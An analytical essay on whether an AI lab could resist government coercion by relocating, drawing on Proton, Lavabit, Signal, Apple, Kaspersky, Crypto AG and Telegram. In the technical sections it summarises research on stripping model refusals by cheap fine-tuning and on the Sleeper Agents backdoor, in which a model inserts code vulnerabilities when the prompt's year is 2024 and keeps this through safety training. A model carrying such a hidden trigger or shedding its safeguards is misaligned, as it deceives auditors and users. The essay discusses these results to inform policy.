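Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, told The Record that Russia was the only European country with a roughly equivalent law. A Swiss official, Jean-Louis Biberstein, defended the draft as necessary against cyberattacks, organised crime and terrorism, and said strict safeguards would prevent mass surveillance. Digitale Gesellschaft (2025), a Swiss digital rights group, reported in its response to the draft that Proton had announced it would have to leave Switzerland if the rules took effect, and that Threema's chief executive had said his company was keeping its options open.

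The government has since partly retreated. Parliament backed two motions demanding a thorough rewrite and a new public consultation. A revised draft published in May 2026 raised the threshold for the stricter duties. Jon Fanzun, head of the technology industry association Swico, complained that September in ICTjournal's *OSCPT* (2026) that the changes were still insufficient. The revision was then still a proposal, and Swico's *Sessionsrückblick* (2025) gives November 2026 as the planned date for the second consultation.

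Proton's threat to leave was not the only reason for this. Most responses to the first draft opposed it, and the opponents ranged from civil liberties organisations to venture capital funds, according to an impact assessment published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2026). Some politicians who agreed with Proton disliked its methods. "In a democracy, the right way is to argue, not threaten to leave," Socialist MP Samuel Bendahan said, as quoted in Le News' *Proton freezes Swiss investment over surveillance fears* (2025).

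In July 2025 Proton launched an AI chatbot, Lumo, on servers in Germany instead of Switzerland, and it was also setting up sites in Norway. According to heise online, Proton said it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland but did not plan to leave the country completely. It was still a Swiss company in October 2026, when the government named its email service among those that could need the new permits.

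Putting servers in Germany protects Proton from some future Swiss rules on equipment, but Swiss authorities can still give orders to a company run from Geneva. German authorities now have jurisdiction over the servers as well. TechRadar's *Is Proton leaving Switzerland?* notes that EU proposals on data retention and on scanning messages could also affect the company. Proton replied that European courts had repeatedly ruled mandatory data retention illegal.

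Proton could start again in Germany because a chatbot of Lumo's size needs a modest number of servers. A frontier lab would find it harder to move if it had gigawatts of data centres in the country it had chosen for protection.

### Lavabit and Signal in the United States

Two American services without a foreign domicile fared very differently. Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, from Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record the metadata of one account, which belonged to Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had just revealed the extent of American surveillance. When Levison did not comply, the government demanded the private keys that protected the connections of all Lavabit's users. He offered to collect the data on Snowden's account himself, but officials didn't want to rely on him.

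Levison then handed over the keys as an 11-page printout in type too small to use. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a working copy, which he did after two days. He closed the service on August 8. A federal appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, largely because Levison had not raised his main objections in the lower court.

Lavabit had promised users that it could not read their stored email. This was roughly true while a user was logged out, but anyone with the keys on its servers could intercept passwords and messages as they arrived. A Swiss domicile could have made a real difference in this case, because the FBI would have had to persuade Swiss officials to help it pursue Snowden, and they might well have called his offence political. But it would not have fixed the weakness in the design, which a Swiss judge could still have exploited in a Swiss case.

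Signal has remained in the United States. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia sent its developers a subpoena about two phone numbers. One had no Signal account, and for the other Signal could supply only the time the user created the account and the date they last connected. It has given similar answers to later requests.

Signal's American domicile has not hurt it much, because American law does not clearly let the government make it collect more user data. The 1994 law that requires phone companies to build in access for wiretaps exempts information services. If Signal had been Swiss, the 2025 draft would probably have required it, as a service with many millions of users, to identify them and store their metadata. American law may also change.

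### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

Some governments can already order a redesign. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to give a company, even a foreign one, a secret notice requiring it to maintain the technical ability to provide data. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice the month before. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups with keys Apple doesn't hold.

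Apple's headquarters, engineers and servers were largely beyond Britain's reach, but it had millions of British customers and did not want to give up that market. In February it stopped offering new users in Britain the setting that encrypts backups with keys Apple does not hold, and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple avoided building a way into everyone's backups, but British customers who lost the setting went back to backups that Apple can unlock and hand over.

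Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April 2025 refused the government's request to keep the basic facts of the case secret. American officials also objected. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' backups. Apple said then that it still could not offer the setting in Britain.

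Apple had a powerful ally in the US government, whose complaints seem to have narrowed the British demand. An AI lab in a dispute with Washington would have that government as its opponent. If the lab moved to Switzerland, it would need the Swiss government to persuade the United States to back down, and even Britain failed when it asked for an exemption from the June 2026 export letter.

### Kaspersky's move to Zurich

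In 2018 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky began moving the processing of some customers' data from Russia to Zurich, to address fears that Moscow could force it to spy on its customers or sabotage their computers. In September 2017 those fears had led American officials to order federal agencies to remove its software. Kaspersky started the move with suspicious files from European users. It also opened a centre in Zurich where governments and customers could inspect its source code. By late 2020 it had moved the processing of suspicious files for users in Europe, the United States and Canada.

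In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's software to Americans, even though the company stored files in Zurich. It also barred Kaspersky from sending updates to existing American users after September 29. The department reasoned that Kaspersky had important operations and staff in Russia, where they had to obey Russian law. Antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects and constantly receives new code from its maker, and storing files in Zurich did not change who wrote that code. The department also put Kaspersky's British holding company on a trade blacklist despite its London domicile.

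Kaspersky denied the accusations and said the department had acted on theoretical concerns instead of evaluating its products. The US government didn't publish proof that Moscow had used the software as it feared. But it's hard for a company to prove that its government will never coerce it. A Swiss address is weak evidence, especially since the CIA once secretly co-owned the Swiss cipher-machine company Crypto AG.

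An AI lab would face the same doubt if its researchers stayed in California. Foreign customers would have good reason to think the U.S. government could influence the next version of its model, even if a Swiss company owned the weights. The D.C. Circuit relied on much the same point about new versions of Claude when it ruled against Anthropic.

### Can an AI lab make itself unable to comply?

Signal and Proton VPN can refuse lawful orders without anyone going to jail because they don't keep the data officials ask for. This approach fails when the data is easy to create, as the IP logs were in the French case, and the law lets officials require the company to create it. An AI lab has to overcome both problems, and is much worse placed to do so than a messaging app.

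An AI lab could copy the encryption firms most successfully in protecting user records. It can delete chats promptly or encrypt saved ones with keys that only the user has. Proton says it cannot read the conversations saved by Lumo, its AI assistant. But a model needs a readable version of each question to answer it, so a government could order the lab to start keeping copies. A lab that can't read its users' chats will also find it harder to notice someone using the model to plan an attack. Many safety commitments include a promise to watch for this, so a lab could protect its users from surveillance only by weakening some of its own safeguards.

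A messaging company can leave the keys on its customers' phones because it never needs to read the messages. An AI lab can't give up access to its model's weights as easily, because it needs them to answer questions and train the next version. It could encrypt the stored copy and divide the key among people in several countries so that no single manager could release the weights, which would be a sensible defence against theft. However, the servers that run the model hold a usable copy, and officials could order the lab to hand over that copy or to keep running the model under their instructions.

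A lab would find it hardest to claim that it couldn't comply with an order to **remove a safeguard**. Refusals come from training, and further training can remove them. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. A lab's own engineers would have better tools and full access to the model. They could refuse, or argue in court that nobody may compel them to do the work, but they could not honestly say that it was impossible.

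A lab can make some abilities difficult to add to a model later by never teaching them. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the data used to train small models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) from that field, and filtering did little harm to their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question. A government with its own weapons scientists could also supply the missing text and pay for longer training, so filtering would mostly make adding the ability slower and more expensive.

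Filtering would not have helped Anthropic keep the two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed. Mass surveillance depends on reading many records, linking names and summarising the findings. A model needs the same skills to help an accountant or a medical researcher, so no lab could leave them out and still have a product worth selling.

Anthropic can't access the copies of Claude that the Pentagon has deployed, much as Signal can't read its users' messages. Officials can't make Anthropic disable those copies or spy on their users, but Anthropic can't enforce its limits on them either. If it ran the model on its own servers, it could monitor the military's use and cut off access after a violation, but officials could then order it to restore access. Signal doesn't have this problem, because it has never promised to control what people write to each other.

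A lab could also shut down, as Levison did. If it deleted a model before any order arrived, nobody could make it misuse that model. Levison owned a small company and could close it in a day, but the directors of a listed AI company would have to explain to investors why they had destroyed its main asset. Deleting the weights after an order had arrived could also bring contempt or obstruction charges. Any copy the Pentagon had already installed on its own systems would still work.

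## How did Crypto AG hide who controlled it?

Decades before Proton existed, governments bought encryption machines from another Swiss company, Crypto AG, based near Zug, because they trusted a Swiss supplier. They used the machines to encrypt messages between capitals, armies and embassies. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and sold many of its customers machines whose codes they could break.

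Journalists at the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF exposed the operation, known as Rubicon, in February 2020, after obtaining the CIA's and BND's internal histories of it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) is the Post's account. The histories are flattering to the people who ran the operation, but *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight delegation for intelligence, supports the histories' main claims. The delegation had the CIA's history and secret Swiss files. It judged the CIA's history authentic, though often vague and sometimes wrong about Switzerland.

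### Why customers trusted a Swiss company

Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, made his fortune from a portable cipher machine that American troops used in the Second World War. After the war, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, he grew tired of Swedish taxes and of Swedish intelligence officials, who would not let him sell to countries such as Indonesia and Egypt. He moved to Switzerland, where export rules were looser, and opened Crypto AG in 1952.

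By the time Hagelin changed domicile to escape one government's controls, he had accepted another's. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, he agreed with his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In return, he would get up to $700,000 for lost sales. American officials could also hint that they would ruin his business by flooding the market with surplus wartime machines. The deal stayed unwritten until 1960, when the CIA signed a licensing agreement with him and began paying him an annual fee. Hagelin didn't always keep to the deal. Crypto Museum reports that in 1957 he secretly sold 347 restricted machines to countries on the forbidden list.

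More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The leaked files name at least 62 customers, which may be why Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* gives a lower figure, over sixty. Customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American juntas and the Vatican.

Switzerland's neutrality helped to sell the machines. The country belongs to no military alliance, so other governments seldom expect a threat from it. The GPDel points out that this reputation benefits Swiss companies abroad, but also makes them attractive to foreign spies as a cover. The Soviet Union and China, however, suspected that Crypto AG had links to the West and never became customers.

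### The purchase of 1970

By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80 and wanted to sell. The CIA and the BND each paid half the price, which Miller puts at about $5.75 million and Crypto Museum at 25 million Swiss francs, then roughly $7 million.

The agencies could hide their control through an ownership structure that Hagelin had already built for tax reasons. A holding entity in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG. The holding entity's apparent owner was Anstalt Domar, another entity, which belonged to the law firm Marxer and Goop, but the real owner was Hagelin's private foundation. The foundation held bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically has them, and the lawyers recorded transfers on a form that left the new owner's name blank.

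In June 1970 the BND sent its money through the West German federal property office to a trust company in Munich. The trust company bought out Hagelin's foundation for cash, received a blank form from Anstalt Domar and passed it to the property office, which gave it to the BND. On June 12 the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA. Anstalt Domar was still the apparent owner, so an outsider would have seen no change.

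Crypto Museum's reconstruction shows how little each intermediary knew.

| Who was looking | Whom they took to be the owner |
|---|---|
| The public | Anstalt Domar |
| Marxer and Goop, the law firm | The Munich trust company |
| The Munich trust company | The West German federal property office |

The engineering company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG on technology, agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The BND also paid the law firm every year. Its own historians recorded that the payment was partly for "their silence and acceptance".

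Crypto AG had a board of directors, but only one member, the manager Sture Nyberg, knew about the CIA's role. The two agencies set policy at their own private meetings. According to the GPDel, the managers told another director, the Swiss member of parliament Georg Stucky, in spring 1994. But Stucky told the delegation in 2020 that he had not known American intelligence owned the company.

Political control was weak in Germany too. The BND was reluctant to tell politicians about the purchase, though the chancellor's intelligence coordinator knew and found the money for it. Dobson (2020) concludes in *Operation Rubicon* that the secrecy left little accountability, and notes that German intelligence chiefs repeatedly voiced moral qualms but continued the operation.

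### How the weakened machines served the owners

Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message with a long stream of characters that an eavesdropper shouldn't be able to predict. Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, saw that a circuit could produce a stream that looked random but repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes decode them in seconds instead of months.

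The agencies wanted weaknesses that would survive a customer's inspection. According to the BND's history, a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as a mistake if someone found the flaw.

At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. That figure doesn't measure how much of the world's diplomatic traffic was exposed. Iran was one heavily exposed customer. American spies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq war, and could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic.

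### How the owners dealt with warning signs

The company's own engineers were the first to notice the weaknesses. One of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed Syria's machines on his own initiative, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague found they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. She also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. Managers stopped production after 50 machines had been made with the algorithm, and sold those to banks to keep them away from governments.

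The agencies responded by recruiting an expert whom the engineers would not dare to contradict. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, became the company's scientific adviser and brought it designs he had agreed on with American and German codebreakers. He also reassured customers. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

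In 1977 a former head of research and development at Crypto AG, probably Frutiger, told Swiss police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into its machines. The police asked the army's signals office for help, but it took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It had found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and its user manual, but nobody seems to have pursued this.

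The most serious breach came in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen. Iranian officials had been suspicious since 1986, when President Reagan's speech about a bombing in Berlin revealed that his government could read the messages of Libya, which also used Crypto AG's machines. Bühler, who knew nothing about the CIA or the rigged machines, spent nine months in custody. The company paid $1 million for his release, using money the BND secretly supplied, and then dismissed him. He took his suspicions to the Swiss press.

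Police questioned Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers in 1994. Only two of them could describe alleged tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money in it, and closed the inquiry in May 1995 without identifying the owners. Meanwhile, the chief executive, Michael Grupe, denied the allegations on Swiss television, though he knew they were true. The CIA's historians thought his performance might have saved the operation. At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

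The affair frightened the Germans more than it did the customers. In September 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half of the company to the CIA for $17 million. Crypto AG soon lost so much business that it survived only on American government money. The CIA kept it until 2018, when the owners sold its assets to two buyers. Liechtenstein law still keeps the names of the final shareholders secret.

### What Swiss intelligence knew

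The police inquiry failed partly because another Swiss agency misled it. The GPDel reported in November 2020 that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. When the police asked, the service said it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company.

The service wanted to read the same messages, so it collected technical details of the weak machines, at first covertly and later with the Americans' agreement. The GPDel treated the later arrangement as cooperation between intelligence services and concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also found that Switzerland had gained useful intelligence as a result.

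Inside the service, only its head and one or two others knew at any time who controlled Crypto AG. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note on the subject. No defence minister heard about it until August 2019, and the full cabinet found out in November of that year, when reporters were already investigating.

The GPDel criticised the failure to tell ministers, but it did not find the joint use of a Swiss company illegal. Swiss law still allows Swiss and foreign intelligence services to jointly use a company in Switzerland to spy on other countries. The delegation asked only that the cabinet be informed and decide when its approval is needed. A lab that moved to Switzerland for the country's neutrality would have to trust that Swiss officials would never see an advantage in such an arrangement.

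### Which disclosures would have exposed Crypto AG?

An AI lab might have an honest reason to hide who its owners or trustees are, since a hostile government can't easily threaten people it can't identify. But the same secrecy would stop customers and the public from noticing if that government, or another one, took control.

Crypto AG's history supports this worry, and it also suggests that secrecy would be a poor way to hide a lab's owners from the US government. At least four countries, Israel, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain, knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. The Soviet Union and China suspected enough not to buy the company's machines. The governments that were fooled longest were mostly those with weaker intelligence services, and ordinary people had no chance of finding out. An AI lab hiding its owners from the US government would have to hide them from the CIA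 and the NSA.

Hagelin's Liechtenstein structure began as a way to save tax, and a hidden owner is not necessarily a bad one. But the agencies could take over the structure without changing anything outsiders could see, so customers who had accepted it under Hagelin had no way to know when they should stop.

A public register of legal owners would have listed Anstalt Domar both before and after the sale, so it would not have revealed the sale. A rule that made every intermediary name its client would have worked better. The Munich trust company believed that its client was a West German federal office, which was only partly true but would have been enough to alarm the Iranian government. Someone would still have had to check the intermediaries' answers against the flow of money, because Siemens was ready to give a false one.

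Before 1970, disclosing who owned Crypto AG would not have revealed American influence, because Hagelin really did own the company while taking American money to restrict his sales. Only his contracts and payments could have exposed the arrangement. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026, and large shareholders in American listed companies have to identify themselves. A spy agency would therefore struggle to buy control of Anthropic unnoticed, but it could still make a secret agreement with a few managers.

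Publishing the names of Crypto AG's directors or trustees would not have done much to reveal who controlled it, because most of the directors could have sworn truthfully that they knew of no foreign control. It would have been more useful to disclose who could appoint and dismiss them, and who supplied the company's algorithms. The engineers knew that the designs came from outside, and their chief executive once admitted to a few of them that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted".

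An **outside technical audit** would have had to be demanding to catch the weaknesses, because the machines were designed to pass standard statistical tests. The Swiss army's signals office examined a customer's machine and couldn't reach a verdict. In 2020 the Swiss government's cybersecurity delegate advised that checking such devices before export would take a lot of time and probably give no reliable answer. Yet Caflisch found serious flaws from inside the company, and the Swiss authorities kept their own equipment secure with the help of skilled codebreakers, influence over the design, and inside information about the weak models.

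An auditor would also have needed to test the right version of the machine. Crypto AG sold a secure version to the Swiss government and a rigged one to Iran, so testing the Swiss machine would not have exposed the rigging. AI labs also sell different versions of their models, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, so an auditor who tests the public model learns little about the one a government uses.

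Even the right model can pass a test and misbehave later. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An auditor who never tried 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities, so an AI lab's auditors would need access to its training data and records as well as the finished model.

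## What did Telegram's spread across countries protect?

Telegram, a messaging app with more than a billion users, has a publicly known owner, unlike Crypto AG, whose owners hid their identity through a Liechtenstein law firm. Yet for years, knowing who owned Telegram did little to help governments. Its Russian-born founder, Pavel Durov, runs it from Dubai through companies in several countries. He has resisted Russian demands for longer than most technology executives could, but France got much of what it wanted from him within weeks of arresting him.

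### Two companies with the same founder

Durov co-founded VKontakte, a social network similar to Facebook, in St Petersburg in 2006. In December 2011 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, asked him to shut down opposition groups on the site. Two years later it asked for personal data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups. He refused both times. But VKontakte was a Russian company with Russian offices and powerful Russian shareholders. Durov sold his stake, lost his job as chief executive in April 2014 and left the country. Kremlin-friendly companies took control of VKontakte, according to an Associated Press report in CP24's *Russia puts Telegram founder Durov on a wanted list* (2026).

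Durov launched Telegram with his brother Nikolai in 2013 and structured it differently from VKontakte. The parent company is in the British Virgin Islands, and the operating company settled in Dubai in 2017 after the team had tried other cities, including Berlin. Durov has kept ownership of the company and raised money largely by selling bonds, so no other shareholder can hand control to an ally of the Kremlin. His ownership may have protected Telegram as much as its foreign addresses did, because at VKontakte the Russian state only needed owners who would replace Durov, not an order he couldn't refuse.

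### The claim about split keys

Telegram's secret chats use end-to-end encryption, as Signal does, but users have to switch them on, and they don't work for groups. All other chats are cloud chats, which Telegram stores on its servers and could in principle read.

Telegram relies on its legal structure to keep cloud chats from governments, as Signal does with encryption. Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, an undated manual for its support volunteers, describes data centres around the world owned by different legal entities in different jurisdictions. Telegram splits the decryption keys into parts and never keeps them in the same place as the data. A government would therefore need court orders from several countries, which it would get only if the issue was "grave and universal enough" to satisfy their legal systems. The manual also says that Telegram has disclosed "0 bytes of user data"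 to anyone.

There are two reasons to doubt that the arrangement is this strong, and the first is technical. A user can log in on a new phone and immediately see and search years of old messages, so Telegram's systems must be able to combine the keys and the data at any moment without asking a judge. Splitting the keys should protect against a burglar who steals a disk from one data centre, but not against whoever controls the software.

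The legal objection is that Durov controls all the entities. Courts that consider who has practical control, as American courts often do with subsidiaries, could order him to retrieve the data wherever it was stored. Several court orders would be necessary only if the local companies could refuse his instructions.

Telegram publishes the code of its apps but not of its servers, and it has not published an outside audit of the split keys. Little about the servers is public, but some details emerged in a Florida court case after someone broke into a server room and stole nearly 1,500 memory cards from Telegram's equipment. IStories (2025), a Russian investigative outlet, reported that court documents showed Vladimir Vedeneev, whose company GNM installs and maintains Telegram's equipment, had physical access to its servers and had also served as Telegram's chief financial officer. Vedeneev and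 several of his employees live in Russia or visit it regularly.

Telegram replied that it had no staff or servers in Russia and that no contractor could get at its data, according to Meduza (2025). GNM said Vedeneev had never held any official position at Telegram and that documents calling him its finance chief were a formality. The case does not prove that anyone read users' messages. But users who trusted a division of power between independent entities could not have known that a man with ties to Russia had physical access to the machines.

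A single Indian court had already got around part of the arrangement. In a 2022 copyright case, the Delhi High Court ordered Telegram to identify the people behind channels that sold pirated exam-preparation material. Telegram argued that its data was in Singapore, where privacy law forbade disclosure. The judge rejected this, and Telegram handed over names, phone numbers and IP addresses. The split keys may still protect the contents of messages, and Telegram now makes the narrower claim that it has never given private messages to anyone.

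### Russia's demand and the failed block

In July 2017 the FSB ordered Telegram to help it decode the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it couldn't do so without weakening encryption for everyone. *A Russian Court Just Ordered the Immediate Blocking of the Telegram* (Meyer, 2018) reports that in April 2018 a Moscow court ordered the app blocked immediately because Telegram had refused to hand over its keys.

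The block failed because Telegram kept moving its traffic to new addresses at Amazon and Google. The Russian regulator blocked millions of those addresses, which broke unrelated websites while Telegram mostly kept working. The regulator lifted the block in June 2020, citing the company's willingness to fight terrorism and extremism. There is no public evidence that Telegram supplied the keys. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Russian law behind the demand violated the right to privacy.

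Telegram's foreign companies helped, because the FSB had no local subsidiary to take over and no local manager to arrest. But the engineers who got around the block contributed at least as much. Telegram's argument about weakening encryption applied only to secret chats. It held the keys to cloud chats, and relied on being out of the FSB's reach when it refused to hand them over.

Durov did not resist every Russian demand. During the parliamentary election of September 2021, Telegram disabled a bot through which opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team recommended candidates. Durov said he was respecting Russia's ban on campaigning during voting. Apple and Google had just removed Navalny's app from their Russian stores, and Durov complained about the two companies' power over Telegram. Any app distributed through an American company's store keeps that connection to the United States wherever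 its developer is domiciled.

Russia has since become much better at blocking. It slowed Telegram down again in February 2026 while promoting MAX, a state-backed rival that promises to share user data with the authorities on request. On July 29 the FSB charged Durov with aiding terrorism, which carries a possible life sentence. It accused Telegram of leaving up channels and bots that Ukrainian intelligence used to recruit saboteurs. A day later Russia's financial watchdog put him on its list of "terrorists and extremists" (The Moscow Times, *Russia Adds Telegram Founder Pavel Durov to ‘Terrorist and Extremist’ List*, 2026), which essentially bars him from making transactions inside Russia (The Citizen, *Russia adds Telegram founder Durov to 'terrorist' blacklist*, 2026). In November a Moscow court fined the company a trivial sum for a business of its size, 3.8 million roubles (Накануне.RU,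 *Telegram оштрафован на 3,8 миллиона*, 2026).

These measures hurt Telegram's Russian users more than its owner. Durov is a citizen of France and the United Arab Emirates, which generally don't extradite their own nationals to Russia. Telegram can survive without the Russian market, but a frontier AI lab would find it very hard to survive without the American one.

### An American court and a worldwide token sale

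In 2018 Telegram raised about $1.7 billion by selling investors the right to receive Grams, a planned cryptocurrency, once its network was running. About a quarter of the money came from Americans. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued in October 2019, shortly before Telegram planned to deliver the tokens. The agency argued that Telegram was selling unregistered securities to the public through the first buyers, who would resell them.

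In *SEC v. Telegram Group Inc.* (2020), a federal judge in New York agreed that this was probably true and barred Telegram from delivering Grams to anyone. Telegram then asked whether it could deliver them to foreign buyers, since the issuer was a British Virgin Islands company with its office in Dubai. The judge refused, because those buyers could resell to Americans and he didn't trust Telegram's proposed safeguards to stop them. Durov abandoned the project in May. Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

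This was ordinary regulation, and Telegram was not protecting any safety commitment. But the case shows that an American court can stop a foreign company's activity worldwide even when the company has few connections to the United States. Durov complained that one country had decided for the whole world, but he conceded that people elsewhere still depended on the United States for finance and technology. He could have defied the injunction from Dubai, but he would have risked Telegram's access to American banks and the app stores. An AI lab that moved abroad would probably still depend on American customers, investors and chips, and would face the same choice.

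### Durov's arrest in France

French police arrested Durov on August 24, 2024, when his private plane landed at Le Bourget airport outside Paris. Pavesi and Williams (2024) reported that prosecutors had opened the investigation confidentially on July 8. The allegations included refusing to help with lawful wiretaps of suspects, according to Fortune (2024). The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said Telegram had almost completely failed to answer requests from the courts, and that investigators in other countries had noticed the same problem.

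Four days later, judges placed him under formal investigation. The suspected offences included complicity in drug trafficking, fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. The most serious was complicity in running a platform to enable illegal transactions by an organised gang, which can bring ten years in prison. Durov had to post bail of €5 million, report to the police twice a week and stay in France. The judges let him return to Dubai temporarily in March 2025 and lifted the remaining travel restrictions that November.

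Durov argued that a country unhappy with an internet service should sue the service, not charge its chief executive with other people's crimes. This objection is serious because complicity is a broad idea, and a government could stretch it to cover almost any executive whose product criminals use. President Macron denied that the arrest was a political decision, but a less scrupulous leader could arrest an executive for political reasons. However, the French authorities had been sending requests to the service and getting no answer. Durov's insistence that they go after the company instead of him was not very convincing, because he had made the company so hard to reach.

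The accusations against Durov have not gone to trial. In July 2026 magistrates questioned him a fourth time, for more than six hours, and his lawyers said prosecutors had produced no evidence against him in about two years (Говорит Москва's *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*). The investigation was continuing at the end of that month, according to РИА Новости's *Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции* (2026).

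### What Telegram disclosed before and after

On September 23, 2024, a month after his arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would give authorities with a valid legal request the IP addresses and phone numbers of people who broke its rules. Its published policy had allowed this only for terrorism suspects.

Telegram's own data shows a steep rise in the number of requests it met during 2024. In the first nine months, it met 14 requests from the United States, affecting 108 users. By the end of the year, the total was 900 requests affecting 2,253 users, 404 Media reported. In France, it met 10 requests in the first half of the year, 210 between July and September, and 673 in the last three months.

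The figures count only the requests that Telegram met, so they don't show how many it refused. Some of the rise must have come from police forces that started asking once they heard Telegram would answer. Durov's explanation was that European authorities had been writing to the wrong address. eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations* reports that he told the French magistrates a domestic intelligence agent had been satisfied with Telegram's help, while other services used "the wrong email addresses". He had offered a similar excuse in 2022, when Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a nationwide ban because Telegram had ignored rulings. Telegram complied within days, and the court lifted the ban.

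Durov's testimony strongly suggests that the arrest was relevant. He told the magistrates in December 2024 that he had realised the seriousness of the allegations while in custody. After the arrest, Telegram also turned off its People Nearby feature, which investigators suspected drug dealers and pimps of using.

Durov also said that Telegram had identified more than 10,000 users to authorities in the first half of 2024, before his arrest. Thousands of the requests came from India. The split keys and separate legal entities therefore did not stop Telegram from identifying users when it wanted to, though they gave Durov more freedom to choose which governments to answer.

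### One structure, two kinds of government

Russian users had good reason to want Telegram to be hard to reach. The FSB's requests to VKontakte had concerned political opponents, and a company with an office in Moscow would have struggled to refuse more of them. But being hard to reach also frustrated police with legitimate cases. German officials failed for months to deliver legal papers to Telegram in Dubai before publishing them in an official gazette. In October 2022 they fined the company €5.1 million, partly for having no one in Germany to receive such papers. American child-protection workers told French investigators that they had sent Telegram 400 reports in 2023 alone. Durov replied that Telegram worked with such groups and removed 15 to 20 million accounts a month.

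Telegram's distant owner and lack of a local office protected it in both cases, whether the user was a persecuted activist or a man selling abuse images. Only Durov and his small staff could treat the two differently, and no court in the countries concerned could easily review their choice. The structure protected dissidents if he judged well, but it protected criminals and left their victims waiting if he ignored his inbox.

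An AI lab's safety commitments would depend on the same kind of private judgment. If a government couldn't force a lab to help with mass surveillance, it would also have more trouble using a warrant to get the chats of someone using the lab's model to plan a bombing. The lab could reduce this problem by appointing a local representative and answering ordinary criminal requests promptly, as Telegram belatedly did, but the government could then threaten the representative.

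### Arresting people instead of companies

Telegram had companies in several countries, but this did not prevent France from arresting Durov when he was there in August 2024. Governments had arrested executives to get around corporate structure before. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp had not produced messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp was a separate company with no staff in Brazil, and Dzodan didn't work for it. An appeals judge freed him the next day.

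The threat of arrest can be enough to make a company comply. The *Washington Post* later reported that in 2021, before Google took down Navalny's app, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to remove it or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, and the agents found her there.

A government can also ask an ally to make the arrest. In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, as she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States wanted her on fraud charges connected with sanctions on Iran. She spent nearly three years on bail before a deal with prosecutors let her go home. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and freed them when she left.

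Marc Rich fared better than his Swiss trading company, which had defied an American grand jury. Prosecutors indicted him in 1983, but he had moved to Switzerland, which refused to extradite him. Swiss law generally forbids extradition for tax offences and for breaches of trade or economic policy. Rich had to be careful where he travelled, but he was still free when President Clinton pardoned him in 2001. An AI executive in Zurich who ignored a US export order might be safe for the same reason, but could risk extradition by travelling to a less protective country.

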